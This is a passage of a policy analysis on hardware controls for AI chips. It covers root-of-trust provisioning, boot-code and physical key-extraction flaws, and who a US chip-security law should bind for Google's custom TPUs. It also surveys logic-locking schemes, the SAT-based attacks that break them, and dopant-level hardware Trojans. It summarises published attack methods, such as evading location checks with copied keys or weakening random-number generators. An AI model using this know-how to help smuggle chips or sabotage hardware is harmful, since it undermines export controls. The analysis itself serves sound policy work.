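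Some of these risks shrink if someone other than the factory completes the chip's identity. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues describe three arrangements in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*. A cloud company that designs its own chip can provision and certify it. A vendor that builds chips for one customer can install the secrets and leave the customer to certify the public keys when the chips arrive. A vendor that sells chips on the open market, as Nvidia does with GPUs, does both.

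A government could borrow from the second arrangement when it inspects chips before export, as the United States does with the H200s it allows into China. An inspector could connect each chip directly to an isolated computer, have it sign a random number and enter its public key in a government registry. A key on a laptop at the test site would not get into the registry, even with a valid certificate from Nvidia. The inspection would not stop someone from using a secret already copied from a real chip.

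Caliptra has a feature called field entropy that partly remedies the problem of copied secrets. The chip has four spare groups of fuses, each 8 bytes long, that its owner can fill with random numbers after delivery. At the next restart, the chip combines these numbers with the factory secret to produce a new identity. Someone who has only the factory secret cannot calculate the new identity's private key.

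This feature assumes that the owner wants a secure chip, which a smuggler does not. An inspector would therefore have to use it before the chip reached its buyer, and fill all four groups so that nobody could later use a spare one to change the chip's identity. The CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with a stolen factory secret might interfere at this stage and register a false identity, so the connection has to be direct. The GPUs would need Caliptra or something similar, and the inspector would need to handle every chip, not just a sample.

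### Flaws in boot code and attacks by holders

The best-known failures of roots of trust have come from designers' mistakes that people with physical access to the hardware could exploit. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. In 2019, a researcher disclosed another in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Both flaws let someone holding the device run unauthorised code as it started.

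Apple says its boot code is immutable and laid down during fabrication. This protects the code from attackers but also prevents the designer from correcting it in chips already sold. When flaws were found in Nvidia's and Apple's boot code, the companies could fix only new chips. The foundries had copied both flaws accurately from the designers' files, so owning the fabs would not have prevented them.

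A similar flaw in an AI chip could let every owner run firmware without the licence check, though it might not reveal the chips' private keys. On Apple's chips, for example, software can use the hardware to encrypt data with the UID but cannot read the UID itself.

Designers can recover more easily from flaws in updatable firmware. When Google fixes a security flaw in Titan's firmware, it raises the version number. The chip can prove which version it is running, even if an older version had a flaw, so Google can identify servers that still need the update. This works well for a company that controls both the servers and the network, but a smuggler who never connects a GPU to Nvidia's servers can ignore the update.

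Physical attacks by holders are the other main cause. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys. They could then forge proof that a program was running in a protected environment when it wasn't.

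The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing without requiring the researchers to extract a key from a GPU. Nvidia's protection relies on the server's main processor, so a forged statement from that processor can mislead a customer about the whole server. The same weakness might defeat a scheme that trusted the processor to report what the GPU was computing, but it would not defeat a location check that uses only the GPU's own key.

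Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the designer can revoke its certificate, and Nvidia runs a service that lets customers check whether a certificate is still valid. To avoid discovery, a careful thief could use a copied key only occasionally and keep the original chip switched off so that the two never gave conflicting replies.

### Why no foundry case is known

None of these failures came from a foundry, and no foundry has been widely reported to have sabotaged any of the four designs. This is some evidence that foundries usually build what their customers order. TSMC would lose far more if it were proven to have betrayed Apple or Nvidia than it could earn by selling a few keys.

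The lack of known sabotage is weak evidence that none has happened, because outsiders would probably not have found it. A researcher can buy a phone and study its boot code at home, but finding a small change to the silicon takes an expensive laboratory and a trustworthy copy of the intended layout, which designers rarely share. Sabotage that weakened a chip's random-number generator would not make the chip malfunction, and a company that discovered it might keep quiet.

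Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has sabotaged a particular design, and a 10% chance that the public would hear about any sabotage. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 4.5%. If the public had a 90% chance of hearing about it, the estimate should fall to about 0.5%.

The past may also be a poor guide to AI chips. A foundry had little to gain from weakening a games console, and a state that could compel a foundry to do so might have waited for a more valuable target. A chip's root of trust will become such a target if governments begin to rely on it to enforce export controls or a treaty.

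## Custom AI chips with several designers

Nvidia designs its GPUs and sells them under its own name, so a government that wants a new feature in them knows which company to approach. The choice is less clear for Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), because Google decides what the chip should do, Broadcom of California and MediaTek of Taiwan help design it, and TSMC makes it. Lawmakers who wanted to bind only "the designer" would have to specify whether they meant Google, Broadcom or MediaTek.

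Other technology companies order custom chips this way. MediaTek's management expects the market for custom data-centre chips to reach $70–80 billion in 2027.

### Who does what on the TPU

Google knows its own AI models, so it specifies the hardware to run them. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company designed its two newest chips in partnership with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The TPU 8t is for training large models, and the TPU 8i is for running them.

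The design partners supply ready-made circuit blocks and help turn the architecture into a design a foundry can make. A typical block is the SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which combines data from many parallel wires into one fast stream and separates it again at the other end. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, describes a platform that combines a customer's logic with such blocks, memory and processor cores. Broadcom also arranges manufacture, buying most of its wafers from outside foundries, including TSMC, and hiring contractors such as Amkor for most assembly and testing. Those statements cover Broadcom's chips in general, but CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a long-term agreement for Broadcom "to develop and supply" future generations of the TPU.

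MediaTek's role is less clear. Jacobs, in *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet on AI*, reports that the company helped design the input/output modules of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth generation. The market-research firm TrendForce links MediaTek to the 8t.

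In a call with analysts in April, MediaTek (2026) referred only to "a US hyperscale customer", meaning one of the largest cloud companies, and did not name Google. An analyst asked whether MediaTek could do more than the input/output die for its next chip, perhaps the compute die, which does the arithmetic. The chief executive, Rick Tsai, declined to discuss a customer's architecture but said MediaTek was adding more value in silicon and packaging. The question suggests that another company, probably Google, is responsible for the compute die in the first chip.

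The division of work can also change between chip generations. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* claims that Google is bringing chip design and memory purchasing in-house to avoid paying an intermediary, starting with a chip it is developing with MediaTek.

| Task | Who probably does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the architecture | Google | Google's own account |
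| Supplying circuit blocks | Broadcom and MediaTek, among others | Both companies describe supplying them to customers |
| Physical layout | Broadcom or MediaTek, with a growing share for Google | Press and analysts; the exact split is not public |
| Ordering wafers | Broadcom and MediaTek | Both buy from TSMC, and the press reports larger orders for TPUs |
| Holding the masks | TSMC | Usual practice in the industry |
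| Loading keys | Unclear | Google supervises this step for its Titan security chips |
| Signing firmware | Google | Inference from its role as operator |
| Exporting the product | Google, Broadcom, MediaTek or a server maker | Depends on the sale |

A location check depends mostly on a chip's keys and firmware, and the work of providing them is among the least documented. Broadcom names its test contractors in its account of its manufacturing but does not say who loads keys, and MediaTek's executives did not discuss key loading in April. Google could provision TPUs as it does Titan chips. If the TPU includes Caliptra, the open root of trust, Google could also certify each chip's public key on delivery.

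### Who "also designs" the chip

The foundry exemption in the June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers only fabricators, and it does not cover a firm that "also designs" the chip. Google, Broadcom and MediaTek all design part of the TPU in the ordinary sense of the word. TSMC makes the wafers, so none of the three could claim the exemption even if a court decided that it was not a designer.

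Broadcom comes closest to having an argument. It describes its custom chips as built to its customers' specifications, so it could argue that it merely fabricates a Google design. It would then have to show that hiring TSMC counts as fabricating and that laying out the circuits does not count as designing, and neither claim is convincing. Broadcom does own fabs, but they wouldn't help its case because they make radio filters and lasers.

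The missing definition of "designs" is a bigger problem for foundries. A foundry normally gives its customers a library of small standard circuits, and its engineers edit the layout before making the masks. If either activity counted as designing, TSMC would lose the exemption for almost every chip it makes and the exemption would cover nobody, so "designs" must mean something more. But a foundry that did the whole layout for a customer that supplied only the architecture, as a design partner might, would be doing both the designer's job and the fab's job on the same chip. The text sets no limit on how much design work a foundry can do and remain exempt. The Secretary could settle this by treating both the firm that specifies the architecture and the firm that approves the final layout file as designers.

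The Secretary's power to request records would be particularly useful for custom chips because the companies are secretive about one another. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, would not say whether a new $1 billion customer was OpenAI. Officials could ask Google, Broadcom, MediaTek and TSMC separately who laid out each die and who loaded the keys, and compare the answers.

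MediaTek is based in Taiwan, so US penalties threaten it less directly than they do Google or Broadcom, but it still has a lot of revenue to lose. Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025) reported that Tsai expected about $1 billion from cloud AI chips in 2026. A year later, UDN's *聯發科AI ASIC 9月出貨 明年營收挑戰160億美元…攜輝達搶攻AI資料中心* reported a forecast of $2.5 billion for the last quarter of 2026 alone and $16 billion for 2027. If Google made a location feature a condition of the contract, MediaTek would almost certainly supply it, even if US courts could not penalize the company.

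### Binding the brand owner, the design partner or the exporter

The Secretary would still have to decide who must comply, and for a custom chip there are three obvious candidates.

The brand owner, here Google, could implement most of a location check. It can write the necessary circuits into the specification and, if it holds the signing key, add timed replies to the firmware. It can also run landmark servers and keep a registry of chips. But Google doesn't always sell the chips itself. CRN reports that Broadcom took a $10 billion order from the AI company Anthropic for racks of Ironwood TPUs, followed by another worth $11 billion. Broadcom must know where to deliver those racks, and Google may have little control over them afterwards.

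A brand owner may also be outside the reach of US law. MediaTek has not named its second custom-chip customer but has said that the customer is not Chinese, according to UDN's *聯發科法說後八家外資搶喊讚 第二家ASIC客戶是誰？*, which adds that the bank UBS suspects Tesla or SpaceX/xAI. This customer seems to be American, but a cloud company in Asia or the Gulf could order its own chip in the same way. If that company's design partner were Broadcom, the US government could give orders to Broadcom much more easily than to the brand owner.

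There are few design partners, so a mandate on them would cover many chips. Broadcom had five customers for custom AI chips by December 2025. A partner that orders the wafers can refuse to send TSMC a layout without the required circuits. But it can't add a location reply to a finished chip if only Google can sign the firmware, and it normally has no access to the chip once it is in Google's data centre. The partner may also drop out, and a mandate on design partners alone would then no longer cover the chip. Analysts asked MediaTek about "customer-owned tooling", in which the customer takes over more of the layout work and deals with the foundry itself.

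The exporter is the easiest to identify, because every shipment abroad has one and BIS can already penalise it. An exporter can count chips, check the buyer and pay for audits, but it depends on whoever controls the keys and firmware to run pings. The exporter may also be a different company for each batch. Google might ship servers to its own site abroad, Broadcom might deliver racks to a customer, and MediaTek might send chips from Taiwan to a firm that assembles servers. Broadcom keeps most of its inventory in a warehouse in Malaysia. It does not say whether TPUs pass through the warehouse, but if they do, somebody would have to account for them there too.

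A rule that named only one of the three would be incomplete. The best rule would probably make the exporter liable and forbid it to ship without two certificates, one from the firm that controls the keys and firmware and one from the firm that approved the layout. BIS could keep a list of the responsible firms for each chip, much as its rules for foundries already give some designers approved status. The exporter would then have a strong reason to demand both certificates in its contracts, and TSMC would not have to judge whether a feature worked.

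### Where a feature could fall between firms

Suppose MediaTek designs the input/output die, which contains the root of trust, and Google designs the compute die. MediaTek's die can sign a location challenge, but the signature proves the compute die's location only if the two dies are hard to separate or each can check the other's identity. Soldering them into one package gives some protection against separation, but checking identities requires matching circuits on both dies. A mandate that bound only MediaTek could not guarantee that Google's die had those circuits.

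Usage limits depend even more on cooperation between the designers. The input/output die could by itself slow the chip's links to other chips, because the data passes through it. To count arithmetic operations, it would need a signal from the compute die, and a dishonest designer could make that die report half the true number. The regulator would have to review both designs and the connection between them.

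Firmware creates another gap when a chip changes hands. A buyer placing a $10 billion order might reasonably ask for its own signing key, so that Google could not alter the firmware on chips running a competitor's models. The buyer could then sign firmware that left out the location reply. The seller can prevent this by keeping the location code in a protected part of the firmware that only Google can sign, but it has to agree on this with the buyer before delivery.

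Involving more firms also makes late changes harder. MediaTek expects its second AI chip to enter mass production in early 2028, so the chip's layout would have to be finished by about the end of 2027, when the Act's first requirements might be due. A software ping could be ready in time, but a new circuit would almost certainly have to wait for a later chip. Google, MediaTek and perhaps a supplier of licensed blocks would have to agree on that circuit first.

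### Chips that stay with their designer and chips that leave

Most of these difficulties disappear if Google keeps the TPU in its own data centre. Sending one to a Google site abroad is still an export, and the Act also covers transfers within a foreign country. A TPU that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan for Google's data centre there might never cross a border, but handing it to Google could still count as a transfer if the end user changed.

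Google could comply through a company attestation, if the Secretary accepted one, because it is a US company that keeps control of the hardware. It may already have the records it needs if, as Reuters reported, it tracks its AI chips for security. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and there seems to be no official confirmation. The report is plausible, since any large cloud company needs to know which rack holds each machine, but "tracks" could mean anything from an inventory database to timed pings. A good database would be enough to support a company's statement, but not to prove a chip's location to a sceptical outsider.

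Google keeps possession of the TPUs it rents out, so it can still say where they are. Tan told investors that Apple and the AI companies Cohere and SSI use TPUs through cloud computing, according to a transcript from VectorShift.

Selling the chips affects who can certify control of them. Broadcom cannot certify that it controls racks it has sold to Anthropic, and Google can do so only if it runs them. Anthropic, also a US company, could certify control itself if its own staff operated the racks and carried out or directly supervised repairs. This matters little for now, because Anthropic says it will build the vast majority of its new computing capacity in the United States, where the June text does not apply. It would matter if Anthropic later moved old racks abroad or sold them to a foreign company.

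Other American buyers would be in a similar position. NDTV Profit's *Google's AI Progress Drives MediaTek To Best Week Since 2002* mentions talks in November 2025 about Meta using TPUs in data centres in 2027. A small foreign cloud provider would be a harder case, because its chips might not be under a US company's control. The exporter would then need audits or pings, and would probably need Google's help for the pings.

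Amazon's Trainium chip is simpler to regulate than the TPU. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs leads the design, though outside firms have reportedly helped with parts of it. Amazon has mostly kept Trainium in its own data centres and rented it to customers. Because Amazon specifies the chip, operates it and can report its location, a mandate on Amazon would cover nearly everything.

OpenAI depends more on its partner. Broadcom confirmed in October 2025 that it was working with OpenAI on custom chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The companies said OpenAI would design the accelerators, they would develop and deploy them together, and some would go into partners' data centres. OpenAI can write a location feature into the specification, but it had not produced a chip before and may rely on Broadcom to get the key storage right. If a partner abroad ran and repaired the racks without a US company's direct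 supervision, OpenAI's statement would not meet the June text's conditions. OpenAI would then have to arrange audits or make sure the chips could answer pings.

A statement by Google or Amazon about its own chips is reasonable evidence that they haven't been smuggled, because neither company wants its expensive hardware stolen. It would be much weaker evidence that the company was obeying a limit on its own use of the chips. If a future law restricted how much computation Google could do on its TPUs, Google could presumably sign firmware without the limit, because it both designs and holds the chips. Even with full jurisdiction over Google, the government would need someone else to check them. Broadcom or MediaTek could hold a second signing key, or inspectors could compare the hardware and firmware with an approved design.

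## Logic locking and activation after manufacture

Most governance features guard against the chip's holder, and some also guard against staff at the test site. Logic locking guards against the foundry, because the designer withholds the secret key the chip needs to work properly. In principle, a designer could use an untrusted fab and still control the number of working chips, but researchers have broken most of the locks that other researchers have published.

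### Overproduction

Once a foundry has a customer's masks, it can make more chips than the customer ordered. Alkabani and Koushanfar (2007), in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, give the example of Alice, who owns a design, and Bob, who owns a fab. Bob makes the chips Alice orders, plus extra ones that he sells for himself. The extra chips cost him little because Alice has already paid for the masks. Plaza and Markov (2014), in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, point out that the damage is the same whether the fab's managers approve the extra chips or someone makes them elsewhere from a stolen design.

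Surplus AI chips would be a problem for export controls because they would not appear in the designer's sales records, so nobody would expect them to respond to a location check. Nvidia could refuse to certify them, but uncertified chips can still run computations. A logic lock is meant to prevent surplus chips from doing so.

AI chips are harder to overproduce secretly than simpler chips. Each Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of memory, so someone making 1,000 surplus GPUs would have to find 8,000 stacks and room on a packaging line. A lone insider would struggle to do this, but a state with the foundry's help might succeed.

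### A lock made from one gate

Suppose part of a chip is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The designer feeds this output and a key bit K into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. If K is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if K is 1, the XOR gate reverses it.

| A | B | Intended output | Output with the right key bit (K = 0) | Output with the wrong key bit (K = 1) |
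|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The designer can also use an XNOR gate, which does the opposite, so that the right key bit is 1. A foundry could then read the key from the type of gate used in each place. To prevent this, design software merges the reversals into the neighbouring logic, so that the type of gate no longer matches the key bit in an obvious way.

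A lock with *n* key gates has 2ⁿ possible keys, so a 64-gate lock has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take about 585 years. That makes guessing impractical, but there may be better methods.

### EPIC and active metering

Hardware metering means tracking chips after fabrication. "Active" metering also lets the designer control whether each chip works. The two best-known early schemes provide this control in different ways.

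Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed the first logic locking scheme in *EPIC* (2008), short for "Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits". The designer locks the circuit with XOR and XNOR gates, and one secret common key unlocks every chip of that design. A foundry that had the common key could also unlock surplus chips, so EPIC gives each chip its own public and private keys. The foundry sends the designer the chip's public key, and the designer uses it to encrypt the common key. Only that chip can decrypt the result, so the foundry can't use it to unlock another.

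Alkabani and Koushanfar's scheme locks the chip's control logic, which moves between a fixed set of states as the chip runs. The designer adds a great many useless states, and when the chip first powers up, tiny random differences from manufacturing put it into one of them. The chip can't do anything useful until it reaches the proper starting state. The foundry reads out the chip's state and sends it to the designer, who uses a map of all the states to work out a sequence of inputs that leads to the proper start. The foundry stores this sequence on the chip, which replays it at every power-up.

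| | EPIC | Active metering |
|---|---|---|
| What differs from chip to chip | A pair of keys | The state in which the chip powers up |
| What the designer keeps secret | The common key | The map of states |
| What the foundry sends the designer | The chip's public key | The chip's power-up state |
| What the designer sends back | The common key, encrypted for that chip | A sequence of inputs for that chip |

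Adding states takes little extra memory, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. With 100 original states and 30 bits, a chip has less than one chance in ten million of powering up unlocked. The designer also needs enough states to keep two chips from starting in the same one, because the same sequence could then unlock both. Alkabani and Koushanfar tested added sections of up to 18 bits, which have 262,144 states. With 18 bits, about 19,000 pairs among 100,000 chips would start in the same state, so a real product would need many more bits.

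The designer can also add "black hole" states that no sequence of inputs can leave. These deter guessing, and the designer can use them to disable a chip after it leaves the factory, if the chip is online and the designer can send it the right signal. *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, published by the same researchers in 2008, extends the idea to switching individual circuit blocks on and off remotely. A designer might use this to sell a GPU with its fast links locked and unlock them only for approved buyers.

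### Activation before or after testing

A chip locked with EPIC produces wrong outputs, so it fails its factory tests unless someone activates it first, most likely at the fab. Plaza and Markov, one of whom helped invent EPIC, argue that activating chips there exposes the activation process and working chips to the people the lock is supposed to stop.

It also does not prevent the false scrap records that worry designers. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 dies, of which 2,000 are faulty. Every locked die fails testing, so the designer has to activate all 10,000 before anyone can tell which ones work. A dishonest foundry can then report 2,100 faulty dies and keep 100 good, activated ones. If the foundry could test the dies while they were locked, the designer would activate only the 7,900 that the foundry reported as good, and the hidden 100 would be useless.

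Plaza and Markov propose a lock that allows this by choosing the locked signals so that a chip with the wrong key gives the right answers to the factory's test patterns but wrong answers in ordinary use. One company could then make and test the chips, and another could activate them. *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of University of Florida lecture slides, lists two drawbacks of activating later in some metering schemes: tests on a locked circuit miss more faults, and the chip has to make an extra trip to a trusted site. The trip should matter little for AI chips, which already travel thousands of miles for packaging, but missed faults could be expensive.

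Activating chips outside the fab does not remove the need to trust it. Soon after news of EPIC appeared, Koontz (2008) objected in a mailing-list post, *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, that the scheme seemed to assume the pirate was not involved in design, fabrication, programming or testing. This is a little unfair, since EPIC does hide the common key from the fab. But the fab builds the circuits that generate each chip's keys and decrypt the common key, and EPIC depends on the fab building them as designed.

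### The 2015 analysis

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed that a long key did not make these locks secure. ("Logic encryption" was then a common name for logic locking.) They assumed that the analyst had the locked circuit's netlist, which a foundry can work out from the layout it receives, and a working chip with the key already loaded, which anyone might buy on the open market. The analyst could feed inputs to this chip and see its outputs, but could not read the key.

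Subramanyan and his coauthors tested six published ways of placing the key gates, using 441 locked versions of standard research circuits, including multipliers and an encryption circuit. Their analysis recovered a working key for 418 of them, or 95%. In a blog post, *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, Subramanyan adds that it often succeeded even when the lock increased the circuit's area by 50%.

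The analysis works because one output from the working chip can rule out a huge number of keys. Suppose that, for some input, half the possible keys would make the circuit output 0 and half would make it output 1. If the working chip outputs 1, the analyst can discard the first half without trying them. If every input were this informative, 64 inputs would be enough to find a 64-bit key, whereas trying every key could take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses. Finding informative inputs is the hard part, and the analyst uses a SAT solver to do it. A SAT solver is a program that finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and the programs can often handle formulas with millions of variables.

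The assumption about the working chip is realistic for AI chips on general sale. Plaza and Markov suggest keeping military chips off the open market for this reason, but Nvidia sells GPUs by the hundred thousand. Researchers also usually assume that the analyst can use a chip's test circuits to read and set its internal memory. A designer can make this harder by permanently closing test access before selling the chip, provided the foundry has not kept a way in.

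Finding the common key would not immediately let a foundry unlock surplus EPIC chips, because the chips accept the key only in encrypted form. Plaza and Markov point out that the foundry would have to change the masks slightly, which takes expertise and equipment. A leading foundry has both. Plaza and Markov also argue that profit margins on chips are low, so even a modest extra cost per chip can make piracy unprofitable. This argument is much weaker for AI chips because they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

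### Resisting analysis or disrupting the chip

A small circuit called c2670 best resisted the 2015 analysis. In the tutorial slides *Logic Locking*, Guin and Subramanyan (2019) explain that it contained a wide tree of AND gates, which outputs 1 only when many conditions all hold. Almost every input therefore gives the same output whatever the key is, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the key from each one.

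Researchers began to build such trees into locks on purpose, most famously in Anti-SAT and SARLock, both from 2016. According to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), these locks and later ones such as TTLock let the analysis eliminate only one wrong key at a time. With a 64-bit key, the analysis is then about as slow as guessing.

However, each input can eliminate only one key if each wrong key causes an error on very few inputs. Suppose a wrong 64-bit key causes an error on just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A circuit with that key that receives 2 billion random inputs a second would produce an error about once in 290 years. The foundry could load any key and sell the surplus chip as flawless. Errors would matter even less when running AI models, since one wrong number among trillions would rarely change a result.

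Designers tried to get both properties by combining an older lock that badly disrupts a wrongly keyed chip with a newer one that resists analysis. Shen and Zhou (2017), in *Double DIP*, soon defeated older locks strengthened with SARLock. AppSAT, another method from the same year, accepts a key that is only approximately right. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) explains that such a key is good enough against these locks because the chip makes hardly any errors under normal conditions. The tree of gates can also reveal the lock because its nearly constant output stands out from ordinary logic, and someone who finds the lock may be able to remove it.

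Some researchers think a better compromise is possible. Šišejković, Merchant and colleagues (2019), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Paradigm Shift*, found that defences that took up little chip area barely disrupted a wrongly keyed circuit, but that designers could get more than 99% disruption by accepting a larger chip. Zhong and Guin (2022), more pessimistically, claim in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* that the SAT-based analysis can break any lock in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the length of the key. If they are right, doubling the key from 64 to 128 bits would only double the number of steps.

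Competitions are a more practical test because the attackers did not design the locks. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) reports on a competition in which several teams with access to a working chip had complete success against the locks they chose to attack. A team without access to a working chip had partial success in every category it entered.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

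Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that researchers have challenged most locking schemes, and that attacks that need no working chip now dominate the field. These attacks matter more for governance than the older ones because a foundry could start as soon as it received the layout, before anyone had sold an activated chip.

Many of these attacks use machine learning to find traces of the key in the circuit's structure. Design software hides the link between gate type and key bit in predictable ways that a model can learn to undo. Some designers switched to multiplexers, gates that choose between a true signal and a false one, because the gate itself is the same whatever the key. An attack called MuxLink predicts which wires belong together, and guesses up to 100% of the key bits correctly on some of these locks.

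Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the circuit itself instead of adding key gates to it. They convert the circuit into a string of NAND and NOR gates, write these as 0s and 1s, encrypt the string with a standard cipher and convert the result back into gates. The new circuit produces wrong outputs, so they add a second circuit that corrects them when the key is right. They report that this resists several of the newer attacks better than earlier locks do, with less overhead.

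The paper does not test its locking scheme against an attacker who has a working chip, who would probably find it much easier to break. By the paper's equations, a wrong key bit at most reverses one of the circuit's outputs, so comparing those outputs with a working chip's would quickly show which ones to reverse back.

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) concludes that no single measure can show whether a lock is secure. Making a lock harder to analyse may reduce how much a wrong key disrupts the chip, and improving both may take more circuitry. Hu, Menon and colleagues had already written in *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) that researchers barely agreed on how to measure security. A regulator that wanted to require "a secure lock" would therefore have no accepted standard to cite.

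### Locked products and AI accelerators

Companies activate chips after manufacture. Intel, for example, has sold paid features this way, but they do not hide the circuit from the manufacturer. Logic locking in the strict sense seems to have had very little commercial use.

The clearest exception is the MiG-V, a processor for high-security uses, but it is not an encouraging example. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Reimann and colleagues on using the MiG-V's lock to extract secret data from the processor. It also cites a 2023 paper on exploiting logic locking to plant a "neural Trojan", a hidden malicious behaviour, in a machine-learning accelerator. A lock adds circuits that can change how a chip behaves, and attackers can misuse those circuits.

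No one seems to have published a test in which skilled attackers tried to break the lock on a complete AI accelerator. Karn and colleagues used two collections of small circuits from 1985 and 1999, mainly because earlier researchers had used them. *TLGLock* (2025) tested a new lock on similar collections. One of its harder circuits, c7552, has about 3,500 gates, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. A lock was considered to have done well if the SAT solver had not finished after an hour, but a state that wanted thousands of surplus GPUs could run a solver for months.

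An AI chip might be harder to analyse as a whole than a small circuit, but it repeats the same blocks many times, and a foundry attacking the lock could concentrate on the blocks that contain key gates. Tests on small circuits therefore can't show whether a lock on an AI chip would be stronger or weaker.

The closest design to a locked AI accelerator is *LLA* (2025). It attaches locking units to the output of the systolic array, the grid of arithmetic units that does most of an AI chip's work. The owner of an AI model then adjusts it to match a secret key, so that the model gives good results only on accelerators that hold the key.

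This protects the model's owner but does not restrict the chip. Someone with an unauthorised accelerator could not use the locked model properly, but could presumably still run other models on it. An export regulator wants instead a chip that will not run any model until someone approves it. LLA does suggest that a few key-controlled units in the right place can greatly affect an AI chip's results, with little loss of speed or increase in area.

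### Who would have a say after fabrication

Activation could give the US government a useful point of control. If TSMC made a future Nvidia GPU with a lock and packaged it in Taiwan, the law could require Nvidia to activate each chip only after BIS had approved its identity and its buyer. A thief who took a pallet from the packaging plant would have thousands of chips that did not work. A location check could not achieve this, because it only takes effect once the chip is working.

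However, one activation normally lasts for the life of the chip, so it would not help if the buyer later sold the chip to a smuggler. Renewable usage licences could help, as could Alkabani and Koushanfar's remote disabling if the chip stayed online.

The mandate would have to bind Nvidia, which designs the lock and knows the key. TSMC would not need any new legal duty, and the scheme works only if TSMC does not learn the key. Nvidia would control activation and could activate chips without telling BIS, even if BIS had a copy of the key. To prevent this, the chip would have to check for BIS's signature before accepting the key. Either version needs new circuits, so it would have to wait for a new generation of chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not oblige the Secretary to require either version, because locking a chip deliberately hinders its functionality.

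Successful activation shows that the key-controlled circuits work with the right key, but not that the foundry left the other circuits unaltered. A lock might have 128 key gates on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and the foundry could sabotage the random-number generator or the fuses without touching the lock. The chip would still activate normally and pass its tests. Alkabani and Koushanfar recognised in 2007 that the foundry can see the whole design while the designer can't see what the foundry has added.

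Locking might make some sabotage harder, because it is risky to alter a circuit without knowing exactly what it does. Hu and colleagues list hardware Trojans among the threats that such techniques are meant to prevent. However, Karn and colleagues describe a machine-learning tool that can identify what a block of circuitry is for even when it is locked, which may be all a saboteur needs to know. Plaza and Markov concede in a footnote that there is hardly any effective defence against someone who can reverse-engineer, copy and alter any chip. An advanced foundry acting on its government's orders fits that description fairly well.

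## Experiments on circuits altered at the foundry

A foundry could defeat a governance feature while leaving it in place. It could make the chip's random-number generator produce predictable keys, so that a laptop could answer location checks in the chip's place. It could alter the circuit that controls which programs have special privileges, so that a chosen program could skip a licence check. It could also make the chip leak its key through its power consumption to a holder who knew what to measure. An AI chip with any of these hardware Trojans could still run models normally and pass its factory tests. Researchers have designed such changes and built one in silicon, and others have tested whether an electron microscope can find them.

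### Changes to transistor doping

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how current flows through each transistor. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, proposed changing only the type of dopant in a few transistors. A logic gate altered this way can give the same output whatever its inputs, although its wiring and shape look unchanged.

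Their main example was the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which keeps 256 bits of random data. The Trojan would hold most of these bits constant. With only 32 bits left random, the output still passed the statistical tests published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But if a GPU used such a generator to create its private key, anyone who knew about the change could quickly find the key by trying every possible value.

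Intel's generator also has a built-in self-test, which processes a fixed input and compares the result's checksum with the expected value. Becker and colleagues argued that their Trojan could pass this test too, because self-tests are good at finding accidental defects but not deliberate changes. For security reasons, the self-test was the only functional test of the generator. Designers of AI chips face the same trade-off, because closing test access keeps secrets from staff at the test site but leaves the designer with fewer ways to check what the foundry built.

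The second example was an encryption circuit with special gates that hide its secret key from anyone measuring its power use. The Trojan changed the power consumption of only two gates, without changing their logic. For some inputs, an altered gate used nearly 80% more energy, enough to reveal the key to someone who knew where the change was. The circuit still resisted many of the usual power-analysis attacks, so a designer who tested it with those attacks could easily have concluded that it was safe.

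Becker and colleagues presented both examples as designs and did not show a manufactured chip. They thought a real saboteur would probably find it hardest to work out how the circuit worked and how the designer would test it.

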